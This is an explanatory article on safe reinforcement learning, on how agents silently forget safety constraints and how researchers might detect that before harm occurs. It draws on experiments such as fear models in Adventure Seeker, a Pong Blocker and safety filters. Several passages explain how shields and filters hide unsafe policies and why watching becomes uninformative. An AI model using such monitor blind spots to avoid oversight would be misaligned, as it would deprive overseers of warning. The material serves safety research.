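# Detecting Forgotten Safety Constraints Before the Hazard Returns

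## How a constraint can be forgotten without a warning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action, and the environment returns a new state and a numerical reward. The agent gradually adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Researchers have used the method to build game-playing programs and robot controllers, and would like to use it in vehicles and industrial plants, where an agent can hurt people or wreck equipment. The subfield of safe reinforcement learning gives agents limits on harm as well as rewards. Another subfield, continual reinforcement learning, studies agents that go on learning while their tasks and surroundings change.

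A continually learning agent can forget a safety constraint without violating it. After learning the constraint, the agent may move on to tasks where the hazard never arises and lose the safe behaviour there. The loss shows only when the hazard returns. Few researchers have studied this problem directly. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning Methods for Nonstationary Environments* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) surveys methods for keeping a continually learning agent safe but does not cover forgetting.

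### Reward, cost and the cost limit

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. In state *s* it assigns a probability π(*a*|*s*) to each available action *a*. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network computes these probabilities, and training changes the network's weights θ to increase the return. The return is the sum of all future rewards, with a discount factor γ slightly below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less.

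Designers could express safety by subtracting a penalty from the reward, but then a large enough reward can pay for any amount of harm. The standard formulation keeps the two apart. Alongside the reward the environment gives a cost, a number for unsafe states or actions, such as 1 for every step in which a robot runs above a speed limit and 0 for every other step. The designers then fix a cost limit *d*. The result is a constrained Markov decision process ("Markov" because the chances of the next state depend only on the present state and action), and Coursey, Quinones-Grueiro and Biswas (2025), in *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods*, set it out in the usual way:

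$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t} r_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t} c_t\Big]\le d$$

Here *r* is the reward and *c* the cost at step *t*, and 𝔼 is the average over everything that may happen when the agent follows π. When γ is close to 1 and episodes have finite length, the left side of the constraint is roughly the expected cost per episode. An environment with several kinds of harm has several costs, each with its own limit.

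The limit applies to an average, so it is a soft constraint that single episodes may exceed. Suppose a hazard, meaning a situation in which the agent can cause the harm the constraint forbids, appears in one episode out of a thousand, and the agent incurs a cost of 100 each time. This adds 0.1 to the average cost per episode, so the agent can satisfy a limit of, say, 25 while behaving as badly as possible whenever the hazard appears. The average also covers only the states that this policy meets in this environment, so it does not reflect what the agent would do in any other state.

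### Limits that stay in force after the task has changed

The formula above describes one fixed environment. For an agent that works through a sequence of tasks, Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, give each task its own dynamics, rewards, costs and limits, and ask for a policy that solves the following problem while the agent trains on the current task τ:

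$$\max_{\pi}\ V^{(\tau)}_{\pi}(s)\quad\text{subject to}$$

$$V^{(\kappa)}_{\pi}(s)\ \ge\ V^{(\kappa)}_{\pi^{*}_{\kappa}}(s)-\epsilon\quad\text{for every earlier task }\kappa$$

$$V^{C_j,(\kappa)}_{\pi}(s)\ \le\ d^{(\kappa)}_{j}\quad\text{for every earlier task }\kappa\text{ and for }\tau$$

*V* is the expected return from state *s* under the dynamics of the task in brackets, and the *V* with a *C* is the expected cost of kind *j*. The starred policy is the best one the agent reached while training on task κ, and ε is a tolerance for forgetting. The tolerance applies only to reward, so an agent may become slightly worse at an old task but must still meet that task's original cost limits.

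Checking the last line for an earlier task also requires knowing the cost the current policy would incur under that task's dynamics, but the agent's ordinary training log holds data only for the current task, τ. Constraint retention is how well an agent still meets an earlier constraint after training on something else. Any measure of it, including cost-based backward transfer (the change in cost on earlier tasks caused by later training), therefore requires data from outside the current task.

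Forgetting is the loss of a constraint that is still meant to hold. To adapt an example from Tomashevskiy, an autonomous car has not forgotten a constraint if it stops keeping to 40 miles per hour because its designers have set a different limit for the highway.

### Catastrophic forgetting

A neural network uses the same weights in every state, so an adjustment that improves its action in one state also shifts its outputs in others. A lookup table with one row per state could not forget in this way, because editing one row leaves the others unchanged. When training on new data degrades what earlier training built up, the effect is called catastrophic forgetting. *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) traces one view of it, as a drift of the network's parameters, to a 1989 paper by McCloskey and Cohen.

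The amount a policy's weights have changed is a poor measure of whether it has become unsafe. *SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) computes a box around the weights of a safe policy and proves that, anywhere inside the box, the policy picks a safe action in every safety-critical state, meaning a state with at least one unsafe action. Weights can therefore change somewhat without making the policy unsafe. But a small change in the wrong place can make it unsafe, as an example in the paper shows. An agent that always takes the most probable action is in a state with two safe actions and one unsafe one. The policy gives the safe actions probabilities of 0.45 and 0.15 and the unsafe action 0.40, so the agent acts safely. After an update, the probabilities are 0.38, 0.23 and 0.39, and the agent takes the unsafe action, even though no probability has changed by more than 0.08 and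 the total for safe actions has risen from 0.60 to 0.61.

The same researchers showed the problem most plainly on Frozen Lake, a small grid where an agent must reach a goal without falling through holes in the ice. They trained a policy on one map until it was safe in every critical state, then continued training it on a second map with the holes elsewhere, without any protection against forgetting. Over ten repetitions, the policy scored a perfect 1.00 on the new map, which also means it never fell there, because a fall ends the episode without reward. On the old map, only 10% of its trajectories were safe, even though the network's input included a task label that would have allowed it to tell the two maps apart.

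That result comes from a grid with sixteen cells, but the grid's size matters less than the contrast between the two records. During the second round of training, the agent's performance looked flawless when measured by reward and falls. Yet it had lost the old behaviour in 12% of the critical states, which was enough to spoil nine in ten trajectories.

### Why the training data carry no sign of the loss

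The explanation lies in how a policy learns from experience. Most current methods estimate the gradient of the return, or of the cost, with respect to the weights, and move the weights a little along it. In *A Generalised Inverse Reinforcement Learning Framework* (2021) the policy gradient theorem appears in the form that applies to cost:

$$\nabla_{\theta}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big]=\int_{s_0,s} p_0(s_0)\,\rho_{\pi}(s\mid s_0)\;\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\Big[Q^{c}_{\pi}(s,a)\,\nabla_{\theta}\log\pi(a\mid s)\Big]$$

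The rightmost factor, the gradient of log π, is the change in the policy's weights that makes action *a* more probable in state *s*. It is multiplied by *Q*, the cost that the agent should expect after taking that action. Training applies this gradient in reverse, so actions with a high expected cost are pushed strongly toward becoming rarer. The other two factors are *p*₀, how often episodes begin in state *s*₀, and ρ, how often the policy reaches *s* from there. A state therefore influences the update in proportion to how often the agent visits it. The gradient of reward has the same structure, and the tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) writes it as an average over the states that the policy visits.

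Safe reinforcement learning methods also have this problem. Constrained policy optimisation, a widely used one, estimates the gain in reward and the change in cost for each update. In the formula that Coursey and colleagues (2025) reproduce, both estimates are averages over states that the current policy visits.

When a hazard never occurs in current training, ρ is zero, and the hazard adds no cost to the log and no correction to the weights. Updates from other states still change the weights that those states share with the hazard state, so the old response can be lost. This loss of constraint retention without any signal is called latent forgetting.

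Hazards that do occur, but rarely, come close to the same situation. Suppose that a hazard state turns up once in 10,000 steps and that each update uses a batch of 2,000 steps. If the steps are independent, the chance that a batch contains no hazard data is

$$\Big(1-\frac{1}{10{,}000}\Big)^{2{,}000}\approx e^{-0.2}\approx 0.82$$

About 82% of updates use no information about the hazard. In most of the others, only one of the batch's 2,000 steps, or 0.05%, provides any. These figures assume that hazard steps occur independently, which is optimistic. If they come in runs of ten at the same overall rate, about 98% of batches of consecutive steps contain none. If the current task does not have the hazard, no batch contains a hazard step, however long training lasts. An agent that has learned its constraint well encounters the hazard even less often, because it avoids the places where it could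 learn about the danger. Algorithms that train from a replay buffer, a store of past experience, instead weight states by their share of the buffer, which delays the effect until new experience has displaced the old.

Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) observed this process in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, with skills in place of safety constraints. They pre-trained a policy on the part of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* that starts at Room 7, then trained it on the whole game from the first room. The agent did not reach Room 7 for about 20 million steps, and in periodic tests that started it there, its success rate fell considerably. It began to improve once it reached the room by itself, but it never regained the level of the pre-trained policy. In a simulated robot arm task, partial forgetting was enough to ruin a behaviour.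 Success at a stage the policy had mastered fell to zero after 100,000 steps of training on earlier stages, although the network still gave high probability to some of the correct actions there.

Wołczyk and colleagues compared two ways of preserving a policy's old behaviour in the dungeon game *NetHack*. Kickstarting penalises departures from the old policy in the states that the agent currently visits, while behavioural cloning penalises them on stored data from an expert. On a puzzle level deep in the dungeon, which the agent did not reach early in training, kickstarting had trouble sustaining the old skill and cloning maintained it. A monitor that compared the new policy with the old one on current data would presumably also miss changes in states the agent wasn't visiting. Wołczyk and colleagues saw the losses because they knew which parts of the game to test and could start the agent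 there. They concede that in some environments it may not be easy to identify the states where old behaviour ought to survive. Losing a skill reduces reward as soon as the agent needs it, and the agent can practise until the skill comes back, but the first sign of a lost safety constraint may be the accident.

### Three explanations of a zero-cost record

Suppose an agent has gone a million steps without incurring any cost. The reassuring explanation is that it occasionally meets the hazard and handles it properly because it has retained the constraint.

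A constraint may also be forgotten without a warning because nothing has tested it. Until the hazard occurs, an agent that has fully retained the constraint and one that has lost it produce the same record, so even a long record can't distinguish them. Returning to the old task may not reveal the loss either. In a second grid world used by Anisimov and colleagues, the agent gathers apples and must avoid poisoned ones. After further training on a new layout, all its trajectories on the old task were still safe, but the policy chose safely in only 93% of the critical states, averaged over ten repetitions. The unsafe choices were in states off the routes the agent took. The researchers found them by checking every critical state, which is feasible in a small grid but not in a large or continuous environment. A shield, a filter that replaces unsafe actions before they take effect, can leave the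 policy untested even when the hazard occurs, because it prevents the harm whether or not the policy would have. Anisimov and colleagues warn that shields may mask forgetting in this way.

The remaining explanation is incompetence, since a robot that can barely walk will not break a speed limit. Coursey and colleagues point out that a poor policy usually does not violate safety in their running tasks, and that in their robot-arm tasks the method with the lowest total cost succeeded about 1% of the time. As an agent continues training for reward, it tends to become more competent and more likely to reach the hazard, with no guarantee that it will know how to behave there. Reporting the success rate alongside the cost reveals the most obvious cases of incompetence, but it cannot show whether an agent that does its current task well would still handle a hazard absent from that task.

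To check whether an agent has retained a safety constraint, someone has to expose it to the hazard on purpose. Such a test is called a probe if it is run only to measure constraint retention and its data is not used for training. The alternative is to wait for recurrence, the return of the hazard after a period without it, and count the damage. A measure is leading if it changes before the agent does harm and lagging if it changes only afterward. Which measurements can distinguish among retention, a missing test and incompetence, and how early?

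## Q-learning agents that return to catastrophes they had learned to avoid

An agent can lose a safety constraint even when its task stays the same and the hazard never goes away. *Combating Deep Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Reinforcement Learning* (Lipton, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) gave an early demonstration. Its agents learned to avoid a fatal mistake, kept training on the uneventful experience that followed, and then made the mistake again.

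Lipton and colleagues define an avoidable catastrophe as a state that a good policy should never visit, and they assume a detector, such as an impact sensor in a car, that labels each catastrophe when it happens. They do not use a separate cost signal, but their setup amounts to a cost of 1 per catastrophe and a cost limit of zero.

### How a Q-learning agent loses a penalty

A Q-learning agent estimates a value *Q*(*s*,*a*) for each action in each state. This value is the discounted return the agent can expect if it takes action *a* in state *s* and acts as well as possible afterwards. The agent usually picks the action with the highest value and sometimes a random one, so that it keeps exploring. In a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network computes the values. After a step from *s* to *s′* with reward *r*, training moves *Q*(*s*,*a*) toward a target *y*:

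$$y=\begin{cases} r & \text{if the episode ends at } s'\\[2pt] r+\gamma\,\max_{a'}Q(s',a';\theta) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The network supplies part of its own target, so an error in its estimate for *s′* carries over to its estimate for *s*.

A DQN saves its steps in a replay buffer and trains on small random batches from it. When the buffer is full, new steps usually overwrite the oldest ones. Suppose the designers attach a penalty *P* to a catastrophe that ends the episode. The penalty enters the target only for steps that end in the catastrophe, so if these steps make up a fraction *f* of the buffer, the penalty's average weight in an update is *f* × *P*. Once the agent has learned to avoid the catastrophe, it stops producing such steps, and the old ones are gradually overwritten. In a buffer of a million steps, the last catastrophe disappears a million steps after it happened.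 From then on, *f* × *P* is zero however large the penalty is.

A larger buffer only delays the problem. Lipton and colleagues point out that even an agent that samples evenly from all its past experience has this problem, because states the policy no longer visits make up a share of the data that shrinks toward zero. If an agent has 500 catastrophes in its first 100,000 steps and none afterwards, they make up 0.5% of its experience after those steps and 0.005% after ten million.

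Neglected states can also distort the values of states the agent does visit. *Endpoint Replay* (2026), which presents a way to shrink the buffer, calls next states "unanchored" if they have no stored steps of their own. The network uses its estimates for these states in its targets but has no data to correct them. The paper's experiments show that this can make the targets inaccurate. A state just past the edge of the agent's usual route can easily be unanchored, and if the network overrates it, the agent may go there.

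The agent then has a catastrophe, which adds new examples to the buffer, and it learns to avoid the danger again until those examples disappear too.

### Adventure Seeker and Cart-Pole

Lipton and colleagues built a very simple game, Adventure Seeker, to show the cycle. A player stands on a hill that slopes upward to the right. The state *s* is the player's position, a number between 0 and 1, and each episode starts at a random point between 0.25 and 0.75. On each turn the player moves left (*a* = −1) or right (*a* = +1):

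$$s_{t+1}=s_t+0.01\,a_t+\eta,\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\,0.01^2)$$

The random term η is typically as large as the step, so about one move in six goes the wrong way. The reward on each turn equals the player's height, *s*. If *s* goes above 1 or below 0, the player falls off the hill and the episode ends.

The best policy is to move right when below a threshold and left when above it. A player who starts in the middle and always moves right collects about 38 points over about 50 turns and then dies, while one who stays around 0.9 collects the same amount every 42 turns for as long as the game lasts.

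The DQN, which had one hidden layer of 128 units, quickly found a nearly optimal threshold policy. As training continued, it oscillated between a reasonable threshold policy and one that moved right in every state. In all five runs, the agent soon settled at a constant rate of falls per turn, even with further training. The collapse toward moving right makes sense because, in a careful player's recent experience, reward rises to the right and there are no falls.

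Lipton and colleagues also considered whether the problem came from learning off-policy, meaning from actions the current policy would not choose. They tested expected SARSA, which estimates the value of the policy the agent is following, but it did not solve the problem.

In Cart-Pole, a standard test problem, the agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole on top of it. The agent fails if the pole falls to either side or the cart runs off either edge of the screen. A perfect policy never fails, but the DQN again settled at a constant rate of catastrophes, typically with 4,000 to 5,000 in total.

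### The fear model

As a remedy, Lipton and colleagues trained a danger model, or fear model, alongside the DQN. This second network estimates the probability that a state will lead to a catastrophe within *k* steps. Whenever a catastrophe occurs, the *k* states before it go onto a list of danger states, and the earlier states of the episode go onto a list of safe states. Each training batch for the model is half danger states and half safe states.

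The fear model therefore has a memory that the DQN lacks. Its lists cover the whole training period, and danger states always make up half of its training data, however rare catastrophes have become. Its output *d*, multiplied by a constant λ, lowers the DQN's target:

$$y=r+\gamma\,\max_{a'}Q(s',a';\theta)-\lambda\,d(s')$$

In Adventure Seeker, with *k* = 5 and λ = 40, every agent with a fear model permanently stopped falling within 14 attempts. The model also greatly improved performance in Cart-Pole, after some adjustment. With a small *k*, some agents survived for millions of steps with only a few hundred catastrophes, while others failed. In the failed runs, the estimated danger rose above 0.5 only in the last five moves before a catastrophe, when the agent could no longer recover. In the better runs, it was often between 0.1 and 0.5. The researchers then raised *k* to 20.

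The fear model can measure danger before any harm occurs, but it measures only the danger of the agent's current state. While the player hovers at a safe height, the reading stays low even if the Q-network would no longer turn back at the edge. The penalty is also limited, because the DQN still trains on batches from its ordinary buffer, so the penalty can affect it only when the buffer contains states near the danger. An agent with a fear model may therefore still forget, but it gets a correction when it drifts into the danger zone, before it falls. Lipton and colleagues acknowledge that the method might fail if a single action could cause a catastrophe from any state, because there would be no danger zone to drift through.

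The results were less encouraging in Seaquest, an Atari game in which the player shoots fish underwater and has to surface for oxygen. Lipton and colleagues counted each lost life as a catastrophe. Over three runs, agents with the fear model scored much higher than the plain DQN but lost lives at a similar rate. They seemed to have fewer catastrophes early on but later to accept more in exchange for reward. Enough reward can outweigh any penalty subtracted from it, and with λ at 0.5, the fear model could lower a target by at most half a point.

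### Is the replay buffer to blame?

Lipton and colleagues tried memory-based methods that sampled failures more often, which should help if the agents relapse because catastrophes vanish from the training data. These methods did no better than the plain DQN, but they report this in one sentence and give no numbers.

The failure has at least two possible explanations. Extra copies of the fatal step may do little if the buffer lacks the steps leading up to it, because the network learns the value of those earlier states from their own steps. Or the oscillation may have another cause, such as replacing the lookup table with a network or other approximation. Lipton and colleagues cite work from the 1990s on Q-learning that oscillates or diverges under such approximation. The fear model's success does not settle the question, since a penalty near the edge would help in either case.

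*Experience Selection in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Control* (de Bruin, Kober and colleagues, 2018) gives more direct evidence. The researchers used DDPG, a newer algorithm that trains one network to choose actions and another to estimate their value. The agent had to swing a pendulum upright with a motor too weak to lift it directly, so it first had to build momentum by swinging the pendulum to one side. The buffer held the last 50 episodes, and the researchers reduced exploration over the first 500. In a run they examined closely, the agent could swing the pendulum up in both directions by episode 100. It then favoured one direction, and its buffer filled with similar trajectories. By episode 390 it could no longer swing the pendulum up the other way. The preferred direction later switched several times in quick succession, and by episode 507 the agent could no longer balance the pendulum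 at all.

De Bruin and colleagues then changed the contents of the buffer without changing the algorithm. With some probability, they replaced the state or action in a new experience with a random one and calculated the outcome from the true equations of motion. This made learning on the pendulum much more stable, especially with small buffers. Keeping all past experience and replaying the most surprising steps more often also worked well. These experiments did not test safety, but they support the claim that a narrow buffer can destroy a learned skill.

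A second task, in which the agent had to position a steel ball with four electromagnets, gave the opposite result. The agent did better when it trained only on recent experience, and adding random states made it worse. De Bruin and colleagues suggest that the task required very accurate values in the states the agent visited, and that fitting the old data may have reduced this accuracy. Designers who want high reward can therefore have good reasons to discard data that would preserve a safety constraint. *Remember and Forget for Experience Replay* (2018) describes a method that skips experiences too unlikely under the current policy, and reports better stability and performance than ordinary replay. With this method, an agent that has learned to avoid a catastrophe would tend to skip its stored experiences of that catastrophe.

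Even a buffer designed to prevent forgetting can lose rare hazards. In *Selective Experience Replay for Lifelong Learning*, Isele and Cosgun (2018) trained a simulated car on a series of road intersections and added a long-term store to the usual buffer. The best of their four rules for filling the store kept a random sample of everything the car had experienced. After *t* experiences, a store of size |*B*| retains each one with probability |*B*|/*t*, so a store of 1,000 will hold on average 0.1 examples of a hazard that occurs once in 10,000 steps, and usually none. A rule that spread the store evenly over different kinds of state worked better when the tasks with less training were more important, as is often true of safety.

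Isele and Cosgun's metric also mixed safety with speed. They measured the success rate at intervals during training and counted both collisions and timeouts as failures, so a fall in the rate could mean that the car had begun to crash or that it had become too cautious to enter the intersection.

Some recent systems keep failures on purpose. *AdaMemento* (2024) gives an agent a separate buffer of failed predictions, and one of the agent's networks trains on them repeatedly until it gets them right. *Self-ReSET* (2026) trains language models to recover from unsafe reasoning. Its buffer holds the beginnings of unsafe reasoning chains and discards the oldest when it is full, which keeps the examples close to the current model's mistakes. But if the model stops making one kind of mistake while it continues to make others, examples of the first kind will eventually disappear from the buffer, as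 the falls did in Adventure Seeker.

### What a count of catastrophes can show

Lipton and colleagues judged their agents by total catastrophes and total reward. A plot of total catastrophes over time shows the relapses. The line would go flat if an agent permanently learned to avoid catastrophes, but for the plain DQN it kept rising at a steady slope.

Counting catastrophes detects a failure only after it has caused harm. If catastrophes occur independently, the relative standard error of the estimated rate is about 1/√*n* after *n* of them, so reducing it to 10% requires about 100 catastrophes, which is acceptable in a video game.

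The catastrophe count doesn't show when an agent forgot a constraint. In Adventure Seeker, the delay between forgetting and falling is short, since a player who starts in the middle and always goes right falls after about 50 turns. An agent with a longer route to the hazard could forget the constraint long before the count rose. The count also combines relapses with the catastrophes from which the agent first learned. In Cart-Pole, it includes four ways of failing, so the rate could stay steady if an agent forgot how to avoid one while getting better at avoiding another.

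### The danger states as a probe

The list of danger states could have given an earlier warning. At each checkpoint, a researcher could feed the stored states to the Q-network without moving the player and see which action it preferred. For a state near the top of the hill, the useful number is the margin

$$m(s)=Q(s,\text{left};\theta)-Q(s,\text{right};\theta)$$

If the margin *m* is positive, the agent turns back. If *m* shrinks from one checkpoint to the next, the agent is losing the constraint, and the researcher can see this before the preferred action changes. Lipton and colleagues instead used the list to train the fear model. The closest they came to this check was comparing the fear model's outputs in good and bad Cart-Pole runs, which tested the fear model and not the policy.

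De Bruin and colleagues came closer to such a test with the pendulum. They plotted the action their network would choose in every state. The plot for episode 390 showed that the agent had lost one of its two ways of swinging up, more than 100 episodes before the plot in which it could no longer balance. They could plot every state because the pendulum's state is only two numbers. For more complex systems, a tester would have to check a list of stored danger states instead.

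Such a probe would have several limitations. The fear model's list records states but not the safe action in each one. On the hill the safe action is obvious, but in the last moments before the pole falls it may be too late for any action to help, so researchers would have to remove those states. They would also have to reserve some danger states for testing only, because the others influence the DQN through the fear model. And the list contains only hazards that have already caused a catastrophe. Researchers could get around this last problem by supplying examples, as Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025) did in *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*. Their agent learns to avoid death in a simulated street from a few example sequences, without having to die first.

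Lipton and colleagues could have run the probe on the plain DQN too, by keeping a danger list without training on it, which would have helped explain the relapses. If the margin had shrunk steadily as falls disappeared from the buffer, that would have suggested flushing. If it had swung back and forth while the buffer still held plenty of falls, that would have suggested the general instability of Q-learning.

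## Counting blocked attempts in Pong

Researchers can block an agent just before it causes harm and record each attempt, which gives them much the same data as counting catastrophes without letting the catastrophes happen. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) used this method in several Atari games in *Trial without Error*. Their main aim was to prevent accidents during training, but in Pong they also used the blocked attempts to find out why a trained agent kept trying something that always brought it a heavy penalty.

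### A human, then a classifier

In Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth. Saunders and colleagues declared the area near the bottom of the screen a forbidden zone for the agent's paddle. Ordinary Pong gives the agent no reason to avoid this area, and an agent without oversight entered it more than ten thousand times. For about four hours, a researcher watched a slowed-down game frame by frame. Whenever the agent chose an action that would have moved the paddle into the zone, the researcher sent the game a safe action instead and replaced the agent's reward with a penalty. Blocking works in Pong because the paddle can still turn back at the last moment.

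The researcher's decisions became training examples for an image classifier, the Blocker, which then took over for 12 to 24 hours at normal speed. The agent mastered Pong without entering the zone. The same Blocker also stopped every attempt by other agents, including one that earlier training had rewarded for going there. Researchers could therefore use the same Blocker with different agents, or successive checkpoints of one agent, and compare how many actions it blocks. But Saunders and colleagues set its threshold to avoid missing dangerous actions, even if that meant blocking some safe ones, so the counts may include false alarms.

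They also trained a comparison agent that was not blocked after the human phase but still received the penalty. Unlike the fear model's penalty in Seaquest, this one was larger than the best score an agent could achieve, so an agent could never come out ahead by entering the zone. The comparison agent learned to stay out most of the time, but its rate of catastrophes seemed to settle above zero.

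### Turning learning off

The agent was trained with A3C, which normally picks actions at random according to the policy's probabilities. With the Blocker in place, the agent still tried to enter the zone about once in 100,000 frames, or once in a hundred episodes. These attempts could come from the random sampling, since even a good policy sometimes picks an unlikely action, or from training updates that damage the constraint. Saunders and colleagues tested both explanations by making the agent always take its most probable action, by setting the learning rate to zero so that the network stopped changing, and by doing both together. The table gives attempted catastrophes per episode, with the standard error in brackets.

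| How the agent chooses actions | Learning on | Learning off |
|---|---|---|
| Draws at random from its probabilities | 0.012 (0.004) | 0.003 (0.001) |
| Always takes the most probable action | 0.079 (0.017) | 0 (0) |

Removing random draws from action selection raised the rate of attempts from about one in 83 episodes to one in 13, so random draws could not explain all of them. With learning off, the agent that always took its most probable action made no attempts, so the frozen network still ranked a safe action first in the dangerous situations it met. Random draws from the frozen network produced 0.003 attempts per episode, about a quarter of the normal rate. Saunders and colleagues conclude that catastrophic forgetting is the problem.

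The difference between learning on and off is more than four standard errors among agents that took the most probable action, but the evidence is weaker among agents that drew at random, where it is a little over two. The frozen network is also a snapshot, and a copy frozen at a worse moment might have made many attempts. Saunders and colleagues do not explain why the rate rose when they removed the randomness. Possibly, once an update makes the forbidden action the most probable, an agent without randomness takes it every time until a later update makes another action more probable.

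The test shows that updates cause the attempts, but it does not show how. A3C has no replay buffer and updates after every 20 steps of fresh experience. At one attempt in 100,000 frames, only about one update in 5,000 contains a penalty, so the constraint may fade between penalties. Noisy updates may also disrupt it at any time. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (Schaul, Barreto et al., 2022) found that in typical Q-learning on Atari games, the preferred action changes in a large fraction of states within a handful of updates. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) describes such changes in states that were not in the training batch. A log with the time of each attempt could help tell the two explanations apart, because attempts should become more likely with time since the last penalty if the constraint fades, but that time should matter little if noise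 disrupts it.

### Reading the probability of the forbidden action

Saunders and colleagues also looked at the probability that the policy network assigned to the catastrophic action. After the agent had mastered Pong, this probability still fluctuated between 10⁻⁹ and 0.3.

An attempt is a yes-or-no event, while the probability is a number that researchers can read whether or not the agent attempts anything. If the agent comes to the edge of the zone *n* times and the forbidden action has probability *p*ᵢ on visit *i*, the chance of at least one attempt is

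$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

Suppose the paddle comes to the edge 100 times between two checkpoints. If the probability of an attempt is 10⁻⁹ each time, the chance of at least one attempt in that interval is one in ten million. At 10⁻⁴ it is 1%, at 0.01 it is 63%, and at 0.3 an attempt is practically certain. A count of attempts would probably stay at zero until the probability neared 0.01, a ten-million-fold rise. An alarm triggered when the probability reaches 10⁻⁴ would go off earlier, provided the probability climbs gradually. If it jumps from 10⁻⁹ to 0.3 between two checkpoints, the alarm would go off at the same time as the first attempts.

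Saunders and colleagues report only the range of the probability, not how it changed over time, so their result does not show that it rises before attempts do. The speed of policy churn is a reason to doubt that it does. But many of the changes that Schaul and colleagues counted may be in states where several actions are about equally good, and a heavily penalised action should be less likely to become the top-ranked one.

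Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, provide some evidence that probabilities carry information about failures that have not happened yet. For each test prompt, they estimated the probability that a language model would produce a harmful answer, which can be above zero even if every answer seen so far was harmless. From the ten highest values among 100 to 1,000 prompts, they predicted the highest value among 10,000 to 90,000. The predictions were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. But the test prompts came from the same source as the later ones, and the model stayed the same throughout, so the result does not show how much warning probabilities give while training is changing the model.

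To find that out for Pong, researchers would need to measure the forbidden action's probability on a fixed set of dangerous moments every few updates. The human phase left about 120 labelled catastrophic observations that could have served. Saunders and colleagues' Pong agent also had a recurrent memory, so its probabilities depended on earlier frames as well as the current one, and the set would have to include the frames leading up to each moment. For each attempt, the researchers would then record how long beforehand the probability had crossed a threshold chosen in advance on other runs. They would need many relapses, and would also have to count the times when the probability crossed the threshold and fell back without an attempt, because a measure that ranges over eight orders of magnitude during normal play could give many false alarms.

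### How the measurement interferes with the agent

Each blocked attempt also brings a penalty, and the next update makes the forbidden action less probable, so the Blocker reteaches the constraint every time it records a failure. The figures with learning on therefore reflect both forgetting and reteaching, and an agent that received no penalties would probably have forgotten more.

Simply removing the penalty would not help, because the agent would then receive the ordinary reward for the safe action that replaced its own and could learn that the forbidden action works well. A cleaner method is to copy the agent at each checkpoint, let the copy play behind the Blocker with learning off, and discard the data. The original agent would never see the penalties from the test, so the test would be a probe that does not affect its training. The frozen agents in the table come close to this, but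 they show only one point in training. A series of frozen copies would show whether forgetting comes and goes.

Forgetting is also easy to detect in Pong because the hazard is simple to recognise and the paddle can reach it within moments in any episode. Counting blocked attempts gives warning before harm, but only where the hazard still occurs, and only after the agent has forgotten enough of the constraint to attempt a violation.

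### Why watching becomes uninformative

The same experiment shows how quickly ordinary observation loses its value. During the human phase, one observation in 166 was catastrophic. After 200,000 frames, when the agent had learned to avoid the zone, the figure was about one in 100,000. The researcher needed about 0.8 seconds per observation, so collecting 120 catastrophic examples took

$$0.8\ \text{s}\times 166\times 120\approx 4.4\ \text{hours}$$

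At the later rate, it would have taken about 110 days. Saunders and colleagues use this calculation to estimate how long training a Blocker would take, but it also applies to someone watching for signs of forgetting. In a session of 20,000 observations, about as long as the original one, the watcher would expect 120 attempts early in training and 0.2 later. If attempts are independent, about 82% of the later sessions would contain none. If the attempt rate then fell a hundredfold, 99.8% would contain none. A session without attempts is therefore weak evidence of which agent is being watched.

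The hazard may also be hard to reach. Saunders and colleagues estimate that an agent playing the game *Montezuma's Revenge* might need 100 million frames to visit all the rooms with ledges it could fall from, and that a person would need at least a year to watch those frames.

Counting attempts per visit to the edge of the zone, instead of per frame, would partly address this. A thousand visits without an attempt are good evidence that the agent has kept the constraint. Saunders and colleagues similarly suggest that a human overseer could take a break whenever the agent is far from danger, which would save labour. But someone would have to define what counts as near.

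### What a filter hides

The Blocker is a kind of shield. Anisimov and colleagues warn that shields may mask forgetting, and this warning applies most when nobody counts the shield's interventions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), which introduced the method, points out that an agent whose unsafe actions are always replaced with safe ones never has to learn to avoid them, so the shield must stay on after training. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tested agents on a two-player version of Snake. Shielded agents did better during learning in every case, but in most experiments their final policies were less safe than those of agents that had learned without a shield.

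In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) trained teams of three simulated robots to cross a space with four obstacles while a filter corrected unsafe movements. When they removed the filter from a policy trained with a standard algorithm, the robots reached all their goals but collided in 98.3% of episodes. They explain that the filter hides the consequences of unsafe actions and keeps near-collision states out of the training data. These robots had never learned the constraint, so they hadn't forgotten it, but an agent that had learned it and then lost it would look the same while the filter was on.

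The information needed to see the problem was already there. At each step, the system stored both the action the policy proposed and the action the filter carried out, and the difference between them is a record of interventions. Gadipudi and colleagues also define a finer measure. Their filter allows an action *u* in state *x* only if *a*(*x*)·*u* ≥ *b*(*x*), where *a* and *b* depend on the distance to an obstacle or another robot. The policy's violation of this rule is

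$$\nu(x)=\max\big(0,\; b(x)-a(x)\cdot\pi(x)\big)$$

where π(*x*) is the action the policy would take without the filter. For robots that control their velocity directly and start in the safe region, they prove that no collision can happen while ν stays below a fixed value set by the filter's safety margin. The violation can therefore rise above zero before a robot is in danger of a collision, and researchers can calculate it without running the filter. It plays the same role for continuous movements as the probability of the forbidden action does in Pong. Gadipudi and colleagues checked their bounds on 75 trained policies and propose monitoring the violation during operation as future work.

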